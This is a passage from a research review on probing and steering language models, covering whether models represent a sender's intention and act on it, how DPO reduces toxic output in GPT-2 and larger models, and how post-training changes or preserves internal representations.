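The direction is often the probe's weights, or the average hidden state for one kind of message minus the average for the other. If shifting the model's hidden states along this direction changes its responses, and shifting them by the same amount along random directions doesn't have this effect, then the direction influences what the model does.

Researchers train a probe to detect information inside the model, so its success doesn't show that the model itself uses that information. The probe may also be responding to particular words that happen to occur with an intention. To check for this, researchers compare it with a classifier that only counts words.

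When a probe is right and the model is wrong, the information may still have reached the output. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) give an example in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Suppose the correct answer is A or B equally often. The model always gives A a logit of 0, and gives B a logit of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct, so it always answers A. A probe could be right on every error, and so could a classifier that saw only the logits. The information reached the output but was too weak to change the answer. Adding 1.5 to B's logit every time would make all the answers correct, so even a constant shift can correct a model if the information already affects its logits.

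### People who want recognition or criticism

In *They Infer What You Meant*, Kwon (2026) used a probe to try to detect whether people sharing something they had made wanted recognition or criticism. In one pair of messages, the first sender says they are proud of what they made and the second asks for blunt criticism, but both messages end "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." Kwon wrote 120 such messages about 60 objects, with eight wordings of each intention, and always tested the probe on wordings left out of its training.

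In Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, the probe identified the intention 74 per cent of the time at layer 6, 94 per cent at layer 18 and 100 per cent at layer 24. A classifier based on word counts scored 48 per cent, no better than guessing. With shuffled labels, the probe never exceeded 61 per cent at these layers. The rise with depth suggests that the model computes the distinction as it processes the message, since a probe that relied only on recognising words should do equally well at early layers.

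Kwon also tested several other explanations for the probe's success:

| What the probe might be reading instead | Test | Probe | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the message contains a request | Both senders make one, for celebration or for criticism | 90–100% | 69% |
| A wish that the sender states openly | The context only implies it, as in a birthday present or a portfolio piece | 87–95% | 65% |
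| Something that instruction training added | Two models from before that training | 99% | About chance |
| The warmth of the message | Trained on warm messages, tested on neutral ones | 63–83% | Not given |

The last result is the weakest, because 63 per cent is not far above chance.

Although the probe could always identify the person's intention, only 65 per cent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies to people who wanted recognition left out feedback. Steering at layer 30 raised this to 82 per cent at moderate strength and 98 per cent at a higher strength. These figures come from checking replies against a list of phrases, a method that agreed with the majority of three human raters 88 per cent of the time. In a smaller sample labelled by the raters, the share rose from 71 to 100 per cent with steering.

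Kwon had to search for a direction that worked. The probe did best at layer 24, but the difference between the average hidden states there didn't steer the model properly, so Kwon used the probe's weights at a later layer. The search doesn't explain the improvement, because the share still rose from 70 to 100 per cent when Kwon chose the layer and strength using half of the objects and tested on the rest. None of 48 random directions of the same length had as large an effect.

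The probe reached 100 per cent in all six models that Kwon steered, but only the first three in this table clearly failed to act on the intention:

| Model | Wanted recognition and got no feedback: normally | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

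The models may therefore differ more in their tendency to offer feedback than in how well they infer what the sender wants. For Qwen2.5-3B, an explicit instruction worked nearly as well as steering, raising the share to 93 per cent. A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 per cent.

### When the same push reaches everyone

Steering also reduced the share of people who got criticism when they had asked for it, from 77 to 7 per cent in one of the smaller Qwen models, from 80 to 12 per cent in the other, and from 68 to 42 per cent in Llama.

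Steering made the models respond as if nearly everyone wanted recognition, so a test that counts a pair of messages as correct only when both people get what they wanted would show no improvement. If the two halves of a pair are independent, Llama's score would fall slightly, from 39 to 36 per cent, and the Qwen models' scores would fall from about half to 12 per cent or less.

Kwon argues that the direction represents the intention and doesn't just turn feedback on or off. The direction is almost at right angles to the one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This suggests that the two directions are different, but a push along either could still reduce feedback for everyone. A smaller push might serve both groups better.

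The effect also faded in longer replies. Out of 24 short replies, 14 more contained feedback when Kwon steered Qwen2.5-3B towards criticism than when Kwon steered it towards recognition. With a limit of 100 tokens, the difference was only 4.

The evidence comes mostly from one narrow contrast. Steering also worked on Qwen2.5-3B for people who wanted to vent rather than get solutions, but in that case word counts alone identified the intention 79 per cent of the time. For people who wanted emotional support or practical help, the probe reached 71 to 86 per cent, and steering had no more effect than steering in random directions. Kwon wrote most of the messages from templates. The main result held on 23 freely written messages, but Kwon wrote those too.

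Still, if a model represents what someone wants but doesn't act on it, training on its errors might fix this without teaching it to understand anything new. Penalising unwanted feedback could strengthen the connection between the represented intention and the response. It could also reduce feedback for everyone, as the steering did. *MetaSteer* (2026) gives some reason to expect the second outcome, because it approximates DPO's effect on a single choice between two tokens as adding one fixed direction to the hidden state. But the approximation is local, and DPO changes weights throughout the network, so the model can learn responses that depend on the context.

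To find out which happened, researchers could use *activation patching*, which replaces a hidden state in one run of a model with the hidden state from another run. They would take two requests about the same letter, one from someone who has already sent it and one from someone who wants it rewritten. Before and after training, they would swap the hidden states between the two and record whether the response switches to the other task. They would also train a new probe each time. The three possible changes predict different results:

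| What training changed | Probe for the intention | Swapping the hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| The model infers the intention better | Improves | Switches the task more often |
| The model acts on an intention it already inferred | Accurate before and after | Switches the task more often |
| The model only avoids rewrites | Little change | Switches the task no more often, or less |

### How DPO reduced toxic language

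*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of what DPO changes inside a model. It examines toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with about 355 million parameters. Each layer of the model contains thousands of *neurons*. A neuron has a key, which determines which hidden states activate it, and a value, which it adds to the hidden state when active. Some neurons' values make insults and swear words more likely.

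Lee and colleagues used DPO to train GPT-2 to prefer ordinary continuations of a text to toxic ones. GPT-2 wrote both, with a probe guiding it towards toxicity for the toxic ones. On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights hardly changed, including the value vectors of neurons that promote toxic words. Many small weight changes had together shifted the hidden states so that they activated these neurons less. The model could still produce toxic text, and when the researchers multiplied the key vectors of seven of these neurons by ten, the score returned to 0.458.

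Later work supports part of this account. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the activity of the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity in each original model to its level after DPO. This reproduced 24 per cent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, but less in three larger models: 17 per cent in Mistral-7B, about 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 2 per cent in Gemma-2-2B.

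Most of DPO's effect on toxicity came from small changes spread across all the neurons. After DPO, slightly more than half pushed towards less toxicity and the rest pushed towards more. Copying the activity of all the neurons that pushed towards less toxicity reproduced most or all of DPO's effect. The explanation that DPO works by bypassing a few neurons is therefore incomplete, even for GPT-2. But Yang and colleagues also think DPO only thinly masks the toxic behaviour, and that small disruptions could bring it back.

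*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) shows how hard it is to tell whether training has eliminated toxic reasoning or only kept it out of the responses. After some kinds of training, the original probe was much worse at detecting toxicity, but newly trained probes detected it with high accuracy. The researchers couldn't tell which of the two their method had done.

Training can suppress both toxicity and misreadings. Hardly anyone wants toxic text, so reducing it everywhere does little harm, but a repaired model must still rewrite letters for the people who want that. Finding that the neurons involved in rewriting have survived therefore wouldn't count against repair. It matters more whether they become active for the right people. The toxicity experiments can't show this, because the model was continuing pieces of text and had no user request to misread.

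### Before and after training

A short search found no study that probed for a sender's intention before and after preference training or self-distillation. The closest experiments track other kinds of information.

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied models that ignore a text in the prompt when it contradicts what they learned in training. They recorded the hidden states of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, took the average for cases where the model followed the text, and subtracted the average for cases where it followed its memory. Only then did they train separate copies of the model with different methods.

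DPO raised the share of answers that followed the text from 55.8 to 64.6 per cent on one test, and from 58.6 to 96.4 per cent on questions like those in its training data. Supervised training on conflicting texts reached 62.0 per cent on the first test. The five versions of GRPO had little effect, probably in part because 61 per cent of the training questions produced no difference in reward to learn from.

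The direction from before training accounted for much of these gains. In one test, subtracting it from the DPO copy lowered the rate at which the copy followed the text to 42.5 per cent, compared with 70.1 per cent after subtracting a random direction. For the supervised copy, the figures were 26.7 and 67.2 per cent. On a set of questions where the DPO copy followed the text 75.9 per cent of the time, adding the direction to the untrained model raised its rate from 46.7 to 56.9 per cent, about a third of DPO's gain.

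Training therefore seems to have strengthened something the model could already do. But the subtraction also did some general damage, since the DPO copy gave neither answer more often. The test also always counted following the text as correct, so a uniform push toward the text was enough to score well.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) used a task that does require different responses. Six models judged pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with one true and one false in each pair. The table shows how often a true statement scored higher for truth than a false one, calculated from Laubrock's sensitivity measure. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

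| Model | Probe, before post-training | Model's answers, before | Model's answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 52% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Apertus ranked most pairs backwards before this training, although a probe could read the right answer perfectly. The Gemma figures are less certain, because those models rarely answered "True" or "False" before training. The training seems to have repaired the models' ability to use information they already had. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, where Laubrock could test each stage, the repair came from supervised fine-tuning, before the stages that use preference pairs or rewards, so it didn't require negative examples.

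### What can change while a probe stays accurate

Even if a probe reads the information perfectly before training, training may change more than how the model uses it. Laubrock copied hidden states from the trained models into the untrained ones. In OLMo 2, copying only the states for the negated statement, at layer 12, transferred 82 per cent of the improvement, so training had also changed how the model represented the statement. In Apertus, the states for the statement transferred at most 23 per cent, and most of the improvement came from the tokens after it.

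Laubrock had already found signs of a weakness in both models with another probe. Before supervised training, a probe trained on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked negated statements backwards. The models apparently represented whether a city and a country generally belong together, without accounting for "not". After supervised training, the same kind of probe ranked negated statements correctly more than half the time in OLMo 2 and almost always in Apertus.

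Conversely, a model can stop using information that a probe can still read. In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial sequences where they knew exactly what information the models needed. They then fine-tuned the models on correct answers whose author had ignored one distinction. A probe could still read the distinction at 98 per cent of its earlier level, but the distinction's effect on the models' choices fell to 15 per cent. Similarly, if the training data give everyone an opinion on their letter, a model may still represent which people wanted one but stop acting on that information.

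Methods that hold a model close to its reference model gave a different result. If two responses a and b earn the same reward, the ideal solution keeps their ratio unchanged:

P(a | x) / P(b | x) = P_ref(a | x) / P_ref(b | x)

With the constraint in place, a model should keep its existing preferences among equally rewarded answers, and DPO and GRPO came close to this in the experiments. For example, if a judge gives an opinion and a rewrite the same score because both are well written, the model should go on preferring whichever it preferred before. This preserves useful distinctions that the reward ignores, but it also preserves misreadings. Removing the constraint, as many current recipes do, doesn't help. In two Qwen3 models trained without it, existing preferences among equally rewarded answers became stronger, with log-odds growing ten- to twentyfold.

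Training can also move the information to a different direction, in which case an old probe may fail even though the information is still there. Studies disagree about how common this is:

- Gupta and Gupta found that their direction hardly changed during DPO, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.968, where 1 means an identical direction.
- *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports similarities of at least 0.998 between the supervised, DPO and reasoning stages of two Olmo models, but only 0.72 and 0.83 between these stages and the base models.
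- In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), GRPO preserved the distinction between reasoning and factual recall, but the average similarity between the old and new directions was only about 0.45.

Researchers should therefore train a new probe after each stage and not rely only on the old one.

Laubrock also ran a training experiment that shows that a repair can fail on a new kind of text. Laubrock trained OLMo 2 7B to judge whether a person or an AI had written a German text, mixing about 2,000 correctly labelled news articles into general training data. On the same scale as before, its answers then ranked 94 per cent of pairs correctly for articles from a different newspaper and 84 per cent for textbook summaries. With random labels, both figures were close to 50 per cent. On short chat messages, however, the correctly trained model ranked only 34 per cent of pairs correctly, below both chance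 and the 44 per cent with random labels.

A probe trained on the chats could still identify their authors in about 82 per cent of pairs. The model had learned to rely on signs that distinguish human from AI news, and in the chats those signs indicated the wrong author. A model trained only on cover letters could make the same kind of mistake with wedding speeches, even if a probe could read from its hidden states what each speaker wanted.
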